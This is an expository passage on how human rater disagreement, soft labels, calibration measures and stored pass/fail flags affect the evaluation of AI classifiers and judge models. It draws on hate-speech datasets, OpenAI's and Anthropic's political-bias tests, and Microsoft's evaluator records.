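Davani and colleagues tested whether a classifier does better if it learns from each rater separately. They used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 raters had labelled for hate speech, with about three raters per post. One model learned the majority's label. Another learned to predict each rater's label and combined those predictions by vote. The second model was better even at predicting the majority's label, with an F1 of 59.5 against 57.3, and took only about 9% longer to train.

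The model's predicted votes also varied more when it was wrong. Their variance averaged 0.170 when the model was wrong and 0.049 when it was right, on a scale that ends at 0.25. A moderation team could use this variance to decide which posts a person should check. The advantage in accuracy didn't clearly hold on a second dataset, in which raters had labelled emotions in Reddit posts. The model that predicted individual raters' labels was more accurate on two of six emotions, or four after Davani and colleagues dropped the raters with few labels, and most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

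Three or so labels per post are too few to show how a population divides. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to rate 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Every rater judged every conversation for harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations, and could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, each combining one of three age bands with one of four ethnic groups.

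Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work and kept 104, compared with the usual three to five. If 40% of people consider a conversation unsafe, the standard error of the estimate is about 5 percentage points with 104 raters and 22 with five. They also found that which group agrees most depends on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but white raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer.

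Raters disagree much more often on some tasks than on others. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites a Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for a well-known set of emotion labels and 0.46 for one of hate speech. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that all raters agreed on 86% of items in a dataset on abuse of chatbots, 69% in one on hate speech about Brexit and 42% in one of offensive tweets. A majority vote therefore hides some dissent on 14% of items in the first of these three datasets and 58% in the third.

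### Predicting how people will disagree

Researchers now also test whether models can predict disagreement among raters. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 15 teams tried to do this for sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical inference. In one example, four raters scored how closely "Have you seen an alien craft?" matches "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5, and gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average, 1.25, is not close to any of their scores, and a vote on whether the questions match would end in a tie.

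Teams could predict the distribution of answers, each rater's own answer, or both. The three best teams predicted the individual answers first and used them to build the distribution. The winning team found that examples of a rater's past answers helped a lot, while age, gender and other demographic details added almost nothing. Another team, using a smaller model, got better results by including nationality and ethnicity. For most purposes, a record of how someone rates seems more informative than a demographic label, which is consistent with Sap and colleagues' finding that attitudes mattered more than race.

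The predictions are still limited. On the irony dataset, which had 506 raters, the winning system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong. Always giving the most common answer got 31.6% wrong, and no other team did significantly better than that. Leonardelli and colleagues note that every rater in the test had appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new raters.

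Muscato and colleagues told four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to consider several viewpoints. This improved predictions of the majority's label, but the models struggled to reproduce the raters' separate votes. Larger models may do better.

### How AI companies measure political bias

AI companies usually measure political bias with a judge model instead of a panel. That makes the ratings more consistent, but someone still has to decide what counts as neutral.

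OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation scores five kinds of bias on a scale from 0 to 1. It uses about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

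These scores record the degree of bias, and OpenAI also reports them by type of bias and by the slant of the question. Its headline figure omits this detail. OpenAI applied the same method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. To count replies this way, it had to choose the score at which a reply counts as biased, but it doesn't state that score. A cut-off just above zero would be too strict, because even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity score above zero.

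The percentage is also a share of all replies, including those about recipes and homework. If one reply in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01% of all replies would equal 10% of the political ones. OpenAI says the low rate partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares replies to paired requests, such as one for an argument in favour of a party's healthcare policy and one for an argument in favour of its opponent's. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair for even-handedness, which means similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence on both sides. It also checked whether the replies acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused to help. Some of the results were:

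| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Reporting the measures separately shows that Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 are nearly equal on the main measure but 12 points apart on the second. A single pass/fail flag for "politically unbiased" would force Anthropic to decide how much each measure matters. Anthropic acknowledges a similar choice within its rubric. Fewer models pass when a grader checks more aspects of even-handedness, so the company chose what it calls "a happy medium".

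Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgements about even-handedness, while human raters agreed on 85% in a similar evaluation. Chance could account for much of the 92%, because scores for the six models tested averaged about 90%, and two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Agreement also doesn't prove neutrality. Two graders that follow the same rubric can agree closely because the rubric has already settled the questions people argue about.

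Each company's rubric contains its own idea of neutrality. OpenAI wrote its reference answers to fit the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. It counts one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so someone must decide which viewpoints are legitimate. Anthropic's test compares a model's responses to the two political sides. A model that flatters liberals and conservatives equally could do well on this test, but it would lose marks under OpenAI's rubric for reinforcing each user's stance. Both evaluations focus on American politics, and Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias.

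A third standard is what users perceive. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. A model can be seen this way and still score high for even-handedness, because users judge how an answer comes across, while the rubric measures whether the model gives both sides the same effort. Perception isn't a neutral standard either, since people can mistake an accurate statement for a partisan one. But a company that reports only scores from its own rubric leaves out whether its users would agree.

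### Training on soft labels

Soft labels are useful for training as well as for reporting. Suppose the store trains a classifier on many replies that 40% of people find biased. With majority flags from panels of five, the classifier would learn to predict a 32% probability that such a reply is biased. It would learn to predict 2% with flags from panels of 101, and 40% with soft labels.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026; first released November 2025) compared classifiers trained on the majority's label with classifiers trained on the full distribution of votes. The experiments used small classifiers and three datasets: logical inference with 100 raters per item, hard-to-recognise images with 50, and the politeness of messages with about seven.

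They measured how far a classifier's probabilities (q) were from the raters' distribution (p) with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the raters' split and the classifier's probabilities is 0 when the two match. If raters split 60–40 and the classifier gives those answers 95% and 5%, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.05) = 0.56. Accuracy doesn't reflect this error, because the classifier still picks the majority's answer.

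| Dataset | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Images | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| Politeness | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Soft labels brought the classifiers closer to the raters on all three datasets. They improved accuracy on the inference dataset but made no significant difference on the other two. Singh and colleagues give the average reduction in KL divergence as 32%, but the reductions calculated from their own figures are 13%, 32% and 16%, which average 20%. The classifiers trained on soft labels also matched people more closely in which items they were unsure about. On the inference dataset, the correlation between the classifiers' uncertainty and people's rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

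The gain on politeness suggests that seven raters per item can be enough for soft labels to help. But Singh and colleagues tested only classifiers, so their results don't show whether soft labels would improve a model that writes text. Matching the raters is also a good goal only if their disagreement is worth learning.

### Objections to keeping the votes

Some disagreement is error, and voting is very good at removing it. If all raters know the right answer but each clicks the wrong button 10% of the time, the majority of a five-person panel is wrong only 0.9% of the time. A soft label would keep the mistaken clicks and make a clear case look slightly doubtful.

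*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates how much disagreement is noise by assuming that each rater sometimes answers without regard to the text. The average noise rate was 15% for labels of offensiveness and 26% for irony. Estimates of how often even a perfect classifier would disagree with a random rater about irony ranged from 21% to 26% before correcting for noise, and the lowest estimate after the correction was 14%. Noise therefore explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it. The correction requires the individual votes and a record of who cast them, so noise is a reason to clean the votes before using them, not to discard them.

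Small panels also give poor estimates of a distribution. When three of five raters object, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the population that objects runs from 15% to 95%. If 30% of people would object, a panel of three is unanimous 37% of the time. Using data with about three raters per text, Inoshita estimated the share of one emotion classifier's errors that was unavoidable because people disagree. The estimates ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the statistical method, and Inoshita claimed only that the share was at least about 33%.

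This is a good reason not to present "60% biased" as a precise fact about one reply. Storing the counts helps, because 3 out of 5 and 60 out of 100 give the same percentage with very different certainty. Gruber and colleagues discuss labels that express this uncertainty as a range of plausible shares. Small panels are more useful when their votes are pooled across many replies. Five votes on each of 200 replies make 1,000 votes, which estimate the average share of objections to within about 3 percentage points if different people rate each reply. Majority flags don't preserve that average, because a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same flag.

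A harder objection is that some views shouldn't influence policy. If raters with racist beliefs find racist posts less offensive, a soft label will partly reflect their opinion. A majority vote doesn't avoid this, because these raters decide the label whenever they outnumber the others on a panel. With either method, the company has to decide whose judgement counts. It could give more weight to the people whom a post targets, for example, or exclude raters who reject its definition of hate speech. A company could abuse this power by excluding raters who find fault with its product. Keeping the votes and relevant facts about the raters at least allows people to check how a weighting or exclusion rule changes the results. Those facts can be sensitive, so raters need to consent to their collection, as they did for DICES.

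The store must still either show the reply about presents or block it. It can keep the votes and apply a rule to them, which doesn't have to be a majority. If two objections out of five are enough to block a reply, one that 40% of people find biased fails 66% of the time, compared with 32% under the majority rule. For a reply that only 5% find biased, the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2.3%. The stricter rule makes sense for a children's product, where a missed stereotype may matter more than a blocked suggestion. A discussion forum might prefer the majority rule, or require four objections, to avoid removing posts that most people accept.

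## Testing an automated judge against majority labels

Before the store lets a judge model grade replies on its own, it needs to know whether the model grades them as people would. In the usual test, several people rate each of a few hundred replies, and the evaluator treats the majority's answer as the correct label. The judge's score is the share of replies on which it matches that label, or a chance-corrected measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa.

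Suppose five people check 200 replies for rudeness, and two judges each match the majority on 190 of them, scoring 95%. The first judge's ten mismatches are all on replies where the raters voted 5–0, so it contradicted every rater each time. The second judge's mismatches are all on replies where they voted 3–2, so it agreed with two of the five raters each time. An evaluator who kept only the majority labels can't see this difference.

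Methods for correcting a judge's errors depend on the same kind of label. Lee and colleagues, who applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to judge models, assume that raters either agree or have resolved their disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. They acknowledge that where raters systematically disagree, the appropriate target may be a distribution of human judgements instead of a single rate.

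### A perfect predictor that looks badly calibrated

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that a classifier can predict people's votes perfectly and still do badly on a standard calibration test. Imagine a classifier that knows exactly how people would vote, and give it ten replies that 60% of people find rude:

1. The classifier gives "rude" a probability of 0.6 for each reply, which is exactly right.
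2. The majority label for each reply is "rude", and so is the classifier's likeliest answer. Its accuracy is 100%.
3. Its average confidence is 60%.
4. Calibration error is the gap between accuracy and confidence, so it is 40 percentage points.

To close the gap, the classifier would have to give "rude" a probability of 1, as if nobody disagreed.

The gap also grows with the number of raters. By the earlier majority-vote calculation, a panel of five would call such a reply rude 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 would do so 98% of the time. The classifier's accurate prediction of 0.6 therefore appears to be off by 8 points with the small panel and 38 with the large one.

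This kind of calibration error measures how well a probability predicts the majority's answer. Someone who only wants to know what a panel of 101 will decide is better off with a probability of 0.98 than with 0.6. The error misleads people who use it to judge whether a classifier's probabilities reflect how divided the raters are.

Baan and colleagues tested their argument on part of ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its creators chose items on which an earlier panel of five had split, with at most three votes for any answer, so disagreement is more common than in ordinary data. The test compared RoBERTa, a small language model trained for this task, with an "oracle" that simply gave the 100 people's vote shares as its probabilities:

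| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranks all three answers as people do | 62% | 62% | 100% |
| Average distance from people's votes | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

The oracle has the highest calibration error of the three. It always matches the majority, so its error is 1 minus its average confidence. An error of 0.25 therefore means that the most popular answer got 75% of the votes on average.

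### Measuring the distance from people's votes

The last row of the table uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three answers and a classifier assigns those answers 90%, 5% and 5%, the differences are 30, 25 and 5 points. Half their sum is 30 points, or 0.30, which is the amount of probability that would have to move between answers for the two sets to match.

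Other researchers had proposed calibration error as a substitute for this kind of distance, with temperature scaling as a way to reduce it. The results don't support the proposal. Temperature scaling removed nearly four-fifths of RoBERTa's calibration error but less than a sixth of its distance from people's votes. It left fewer very large misses but also fewer nearly perfect predictions, because a single temperature flattens every prediction, including those that were already right.

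Baan and colleagues also asked what a realistically good result would look like. They drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item, treated them as a prediction of the full 100, and then repeated this with another draw. The errors from the two draws had almost the same distribution, with a total variation distance of 0.022 between them. The distance between RoBERTa's errors and those from the first draw was 0.500 before temperature scaling and 0.454 after it, so the model remained far less accurate than a small group of people.

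Even a judge that predicts the exact share of the population who would call a reply rude will appear to be wrong when it is compared with a small sample of votes. If that share is 60%, the share in a random sample differs from it by an average of 9 points with 20 people, 17 points with five and 23 points with three. For a dataset with five votes per reply, the baseline for a judge's average error on such replies should therefore be about 17 points, not zero.

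*Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (Bakshi, Wang and Shahid, 2026) includes this allowance in its test. Ten volunteers chose the better chart in each of 24 pairs or called the two equal, and five models made each choice ten times. As a baseline, the researchers simulated a predictor that matched the volunteers' preferences as closely as ten votes allow. Four of the models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.5, were about four times as far from the volunteers as this predictor.

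The four models were also too consistent. On 21 to 24 of the 24 pairs, a model's choices varied less from run to run than the volunteers' choices varied from person to person, compared with an average of 11 pairs for the simulated predictor. The typical difference was about 0.9 bits of entropy, a measure of spread, which is roughly the difference between a 68–32 vote and a unanimous one. (The variation between runs depends partly on the sampling temperature, here 0.75.)

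The fifth model, Phi-4 Multimodal, seemed to match the spread of the volunteers' answers much better, but its varied answers probably came from confusion, since it misidentified the type of chart or failed to name one in 57% of its responses. A judge's answers can vary about as much as people's do even if it doesn't understand what people disagree about.

Adding more judge models doesn't necessarily reproduce the spread of human opinion either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the votes of nine judge models with ChaosNLI's 100 human votes. The judges tended to settle on the same answer where people were divided. The average distance between the judges' votes and the human votes was 0.19 on the third of items where people agreed most, 0.26 on the middle third and 0.35 on the third where they agreed least. Chance explains some of that rise, because the votes of nine randomly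 chosen people would also differ more from the 100 votes on disputed items. But their average distance would be only about 0.18 even if opinion were split evenly among the three answers.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) found the same pattern in emotion labels for 2,000 texts, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence. GPT-5.4-mini's divergence from people was 0.45 on texts where the raters all agreed and 0.65 where they all disagreed. Qwen3-8B did much better than the other three models on the clear texts, at 0.31, but lost most of its lead on the disputed ones, at 0.57. An evaluator who tested these models only on clear texts would overestimate how well they reproduce people's judgements on less clear ones.

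Improving either a classifier's match to the raters' votes or its calibration against the majority label can make the other worse. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained several classifiers to recognise 28 emotions in Reddit comments. Their method came closest to the raters' votes, with a divergence of 0.490 against 0.516 or more for the alternatives. But its calibration error against the majority was 0.193, compared with 0.061 for an ordinary classifier trained on majority labels. Temperature scaling also improved one measure while worsening the other, and they recommend reporting both.

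The distance can also help a system decide when not to answer. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024), one model labels a text and a second estimates how people would vote on it. If their outputs are far apart, the system gives no label. For logical inference, where the second model could learn from ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item, this worked better than abstaining when confidence was low. For hate speech, it did only about as well as the alternatives. The usual three to five votes per post were too few to learn from, so Khurana and colleagues had to model individual raters who had each labelled more than 2,000 posts.

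### Raters who would accept either answer

Keeping all the votes doesn't help if the form didn't let raters give their full opinion. Suppose a store's AI assistant tells a shopper, "As I said, you need the receipt", and the store asks raters whether this is rude. Some will find it rude, some won't, and others will think either answer is reasonable, because it depends on a tone of voice that text doesn't convey. If the form offers only "yes" and "no", these last raters have to pick one.

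Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine what this does to the testing of judges. A simple equation connects raters' forced choices to the response sets they would give if asked to mark every reasonable answer:

O = Fθ

Here θ is the share of raters with each response set, F is the probability that a rater with a given response set picks each answer when forced to choose, and O is the share of raters who pick each answer.

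Suppose 30% of raters would accept only "yes", 40% would accept only "no" and 30% would accept both. When forced to choose, those who accept both pick "yes" one time in five. The equation gives

yes: 1 × 0.30 + 0 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.36

no: 0 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.64

Only 36% of raters call the reply rude, but 60% would accept that description. The store now tests two judges by asking each of them many times:

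| | Accepts only "yes" | Accepts only "no" | Accepts both | Picks "yes" when forced | Would accept "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 40% | 30% | 36% | 60% |
| Judge A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 54% | 60% |
| Judge B | 36% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 36% |

Judge A matches people exactly on which answers are reasonable for the reply, but when both are, it picks "yes" four times in five. Its usual answer is therefore "yes" while the majority's is "no", so the test counts it as wrong. Judge B never rates both answers as reasonable, yet its forced choices match people's perfectly. Comparing the full distribution of votes makes the mistake worse, because judge B then gets a perfect score.

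The store can't tell from the forced choices which answers raters would accept. The raters' 36% would also result if nobody accepted both answers, or if 72% accepted both and chose between them at random. Drafts of the study, first released as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), include a proof that the response sets can be recovered only when the task rules out accepting more than one answer.

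People and models may choose differently in these cases because the instructions don't cover them, so each falls back on a habit. A person might give the assistant the benefit of the doubt, while a model trained to be careful about offensive language might answer "yes" whenever it could be true. The drafts measure such habits in models, but not their causes. When models rated the fluency of summaries, the chance that a model would also accept "fluent" after picking "not fluent" ranged from about 10% to 53%, depending on the model. The researchers didn't measure this in people, but they infer from the large differences between models that people differ from judge models too.

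### How the wrong judge gets chosen

In the final version of the study, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. For each task, they picked the judge that agreed best with people's forced choices and the judge that agreed best with people's response sets, then compared how well the two performed work a company might want from them. The judge picked for its agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse.

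The drafts, which used fewer models, describe two tasks for a judge. In content filtering, the judge decides which outputs to block and is scored on how often its decisions match people's. In prevalence estimation, the judge estimates what share of outputs have some property and is scored on how far its estimate is from people's. Both tasks start by applying a threshold to the share of raters who would accept an answer. If the store blocks replies that at least half of raters would accept as rude, it should block the receipt reply, because 60% of people would accept that answer. Judge A would block it, but judge B would let it through.

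The error in a reported rate can be large. In one draft, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did best on one of the forced-choice measures. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share, so a company could report that 88% of its summaries were fluent when the better judge would have estimated 60%. On one of the logical inference tasks, however, the judge that agreed best with forced choices also gave the best estimate.

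These results depend on assumptions about the raters. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so in the drafts the researchers simulated response sets. They varied the chance that someone who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, over the range they had measured in models. The advantage of response sets grew as that chance rose. If real raters seldom accept both answers, choosing a judge by forced choice would do less damage than the 31% loss suggests. That figure is also the largest loss, not a typical one.

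The study's definition of a correct decision also favours response sets, because it is based on what raters would accept. That suits a store that wants to avoid any reply that many customers could reasonably find rude. If a store instead wants to block only the replies that most people call rude when they have to decide, forced choices are the right target, and judge A would block too much.

### Asking for every reasonable answer

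The remedy that needs the fewest ratings is to remove the ambiguity from the task. The store could add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable, or it could tell them to answer "yes" if any customer could reasonably take offence. In the drafts' simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on an ambiguous one.

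When no rule can cover every case, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets from both people and judges. The evaluator calculates the share of people who would accept each answer and compares these shares with the judge's by mean squared error. The shares can add up to more than 100% because a rater can accept more than one answer. For the receipt reply, people's shares are 60% for "yes" and 70% for "no". Judge A's shares are the same, so its error is zero. Judge B's are 36% and 64%, so it now ranks second.

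If the store has already collected forced choices, it can ask a small sample of raters the question both ways. Let β be the chance that someone who picks "no" would also accept "yes". Then

share who would accept "yes" = share who pick "yes" + β × share who pick "no"

In the example, 64% of raters pick "no", and 24% of all raters pick "no" but would accept both answers, so β is 0.24 / 0.64 = 0.375. The formula then gives the correct value, 0.36 + 0.375 × 0.64 = 0.60. The drafts report that this shortcut chose judges almost as well as complete response sets did. The shortcut used a sample of 100 paired ratings according to the main text, but 200 according to an appendix.

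The shortcut assumes that β is the same for every item in a task, which is often implausible. If only 5% of raters call a friendly reply rude and β is 0.375, the formula estimates that 41% would accept "rude", when the true share is probably close to 5%. The experiments couldn't have revealed this problem, because the researchers gave their simulated raters the same β for every item in a task. A store using the shortcut should at least estimate β separately for replies that few raters call rude and replies that split them.

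The model behind the equation also assumes that all raters who accept both answers choose between them with the same probabilities. If older raters tend to pick "no" in such cases and younger raters tend to pick "yes", a β measured on one group will be wrong for the other.

Where forced choices are all an evaluator has, comparing distributions is usually better than comparing majority labels. The drafts' main text recommends the KL divergence from people's votes to the judge's, which is very large when a judge almost never gives an answer that many people choose. With this measure, the chosen judges were nearly as good as those chosen by response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. (The direction matters, and one figure caption in the drafts gives the opposite one as the better choice, so an evaluator should try both.)

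Response sets take more effort to collect when there are many options. When the only options are "yes" and "no", raters may even find response sets easier than single answers, since they don't have to agonise over which one to pick. A 1-to-5 scale has 31 possible response sets, and eight raters are too few to estimate how common each one is. The researchers had this problem with their own data, a set of summaries that eight people had graded from 1 to 5. To get stable estimates, they turned the grades into yes/no labels with a cut-off at 4.

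## What an auditor can reconstruct from stored flags

Once the store has chosen a judge, it has to decide how much of each judgement to keep. Suppose a shopper complains that her refund took three weeks when the assistant had promised it within five days. An auditor looks up that answer in the store's test records and finds the word "pass". What else the auditor can learn depends on what the evaluation software saved with the flag.

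### What Microsoft's evaluators save

Microsoft publishes sample records from its evaluators for AI agents. Intent Resolution judges whether the agent understood what the user wanted, and Task Adherence judges whether it followed its instructions:

| Field | Intent Resolution | Task Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Score | 4 | No such field |
| Threshold | 3 | 3 |
| Reason | The agent understood that the user wanted to book a flight to Paris | The agent followed its instructions |

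The first record shows that the agent scored one grade above the pass threshold. The second has the same threshold but no score to compare with it, so the threshold is no use to an auditor.

Microsoft's Task Adherence evaluator used to give a score. In an example from the 2025 documentation *Agent evaluators (preview)*, a user asks how to keep a rose garden healthy in summer, and the agent replies that she should water the roses regularly and trim them occasionally. The evaluator gives this reply 2 out of 5 and fails it because it "partially addresses the query" but lacks important details. The newer page, *Agent evaluators (preview) (classic)*, has the same reply, but the evaluator outputs only a fail and the same reason. The page still explains that a higher score means better adherence. An auditor with the older record can see that the reply missed the pass mark by one grade, but an auditor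 with only the newer flag couldn't distinguish it from a reply that ignored the question.

It is hard to find out when or why the score disappeared. The release history in Microsoft's *Azure AI Evaluation client library for Python* runs to February 2026 and has no entry about it. The closest entry is from July 2025, when Microsoft announced a new version of Task Adherence that had "less variance", ran faster and used fewer tokens. An October 2025 entry lists a numerical score among the outputs of every evaluator, though for a pass/fail evaluator that number might just be 1 or 0.

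The current definition suggests a possible reason. According to Microsoft's *evaluation Package*, Task Adherence now checks for a "material failure" in any of three areas: achieving the user's goal, respecting rules such as those on privacy, and following required procedures. A failure is material if, for example, it makes the output unusable or breaks an explicit constraint. That is closer to a yes/no question than "How well did the agent follow its instructions?", but the flag doesn't show which area the agent failed in. The advice about roses is thin but usable, so it might pass under the new definition. Microsoft's evaluator of the same name for its .NET programming platform returns a score from 1 to 5.

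Scores can also be hard to interpret if the record omits the rule that produced the flag. Another of Microsoft's evaluators compares an agent's steps with an expected sequence. Two of its three settings allow extra steps, and the third requires an exact match. In the sample record, the agent passes with a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.85, which means it took every expected step and some extra ones. But the sample configuration uses the exact-match setting, under which this agent should fail. A field for the setting would help an auditor explain the pass, but the record has none.

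### Questions that each kind of record can answer

Flags are enough to answer some questions. They show how many outputs failed, which ones, and whether the store followed its own rule of releasing only versions with a pass rate above 90%. Other questions need more. In this table, a full record contains the score, the threshold, each rater's answer, the judge's version, a status field, and the text of the question, the source passage and the answer:

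| Auditor's question | Flags only | Flags and reasons | Full records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a stricter threshold have caught this? | Unknown | A guess, if the reason mentions a fault | Yes or no, from the score |
| How close was the call? | Unknown | A guess from the wording | The distance from score to threshold |
| Did the raters agree? | Unknown | Only if each rater gave a reason | The individual answers |
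| Did quality change over time? | Only whether the pass rate changed | Also whether the faults changed | Regrade old and new outputs with one judge |
| Did the evaluator assess this output at all? | Unknown if errors count as passes | Usually | The status field |
| Was the verdict right? | Unknown | Partly, if the reason is specific | Check the answer against the source |

Scores also help an auditor judge whether the store's threshold was reasonable. The refund answer scored 4, so only a threshold of 5 would have caught it. Suppose that of the 184 answers that passed, 34 scored 3, 60 scored 4 and 90 scored 5. Raising the threshold to 5 would have failed 94 more answers and cut the pass rate from 92% to 45%. If most of those 94 answers were harmless, the store had a good reason not to be that strict, and a separate check for promised dates might have been a better remedy. An auditor with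 only the flags can't make this calculation, so she can't tell whether the threshold was careless or a sensible compromise.

### Passes without an evaluation

A pass doesn't always mean that the evaluator found the output acceptable. Microsoft's classic tool-call evaluator checks whether an agent used the right tools with the right inputs. If the agent uses a tool that the evaluator doesn't support, the evaluator returns a pass with an explanation that it couldn't assess the tool. Microsoft says this makes such cases easy to filter out, but only a team that keeps the explanations can do so. Suppose an agent runs 200 times and uses an unsupported tool in 100 of them. If 70 of the other 100 runs pass, the recorded pass rate is 85%, but the rate among runs that the evaluator could assess is 70%.

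Like a flag, a score may not show whether a check took place. OpenAI's moderation service checks text and images for 13 kinds of harmful content, but some categories, including harassment, cover only text. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide explains that an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in those categories. An auditor could mistake that 0 for strong evidence that the image isn't harassing. The full response prevents this mistake by listing the types of input used for each score. In OpenAI's example of an image, the list for harassment is empty. The service can also return an error instead of scores when it can't finish checking generated content. A developer who saves every result other than "flagged" as a pass would record those errors as passes.

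Bugs have also produced false passes. According to the release notes in NewReleases' *github Azure/azure-sdk-for-python azure-ai-evaluation_1.16.7* (2026), Microsoft's software had been counting outputs with no results as passed. It passed an output if the number of passes equalled the number of results minus the number of errors, and when there were no results, both sides were zero. Microsoft fixed this in May 2026 and added a status field with the values "completed", "error" and "skipped".

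The same release fixed an evaluator that had labelled every result "pass" whatever its score. A month earlier, Microsoft had corrected the attack success rate in its safety tests, the share of simulated attacks that got harmful output from a model. The rate had always come out as 0% because, according to NewReleases' *github Azure/azure-sdk-for-python azure-ai-evaluation_1.16.3* (2026), the software treated a field called "passed" as meaning that the output was safe, when it only meant that the evaluation had finished. Microsoft went back to comparing scores with thresholds.

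Until Microsoft fixed a bug in July 2025, its software rounded decimal scores down before comparing them with the threshold, so a score of 0.9375 became 0 and failed. An auditor who had the original score and the threshold could spot the error and correct the flag. If only the flag were stored, the output would look like any other failure.

### When the judge changes

A pass rate can rise or fall because the evaluator has changed, even if the outputs are the same. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem in Perspective API, the toxicity detector mentioned earlier, which its owners retrained frequently. Researchers often compared their own models' toxicity scores with scores that others had published months or years before. When Pozzobon and colleagues used a recent version of Perspective to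 rescore all the models in HELM, a widely used public comparison of language models, the models ranked differently. They needed the models' outputs to discover this, because the old scores alone wouldn't have revealed it.

Commercial evaluators have recently changed just as much. Until July 2025, Microsoft's tool-call evaluator gave the share of an agent's tool calls that were correct, from 0 to 1, but it then switched to grades from 1 to 5. A stored score of 1 is therefore the best possible before the change and the worst possible after it. In February 2026, Fiddler, which sells AI monitoring software, changed its answer-relevance evaluator from yes/no to three grades. An average of 0.5 used to mean that half the answers passed, but it can now mean that every answer was "medium".

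Replacing the judge model can also change the pass rate, as the German law exams showed. In a test for Microsoft's blog post *Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, 2026), five models each graded the same output 100 times with the Intent Resolution evaluator. The table shows the share of grades that would pass at three thresholds:

| Judge | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 100% | 52% | 0% |
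| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 96% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 10% |

At the default threshold of 3, the flags are the same whichever model is the judge. At a threshold of 4, switching the judge from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-4o-mini would raise the pass rate from 52% to 100%, though only for this one output. Microsoft recommended o3-mini as the judge for its agent evaluators in its 2025 documentation and recommends GPT-5-mini in the current version, so customers who follow its advice will have changed judges too.

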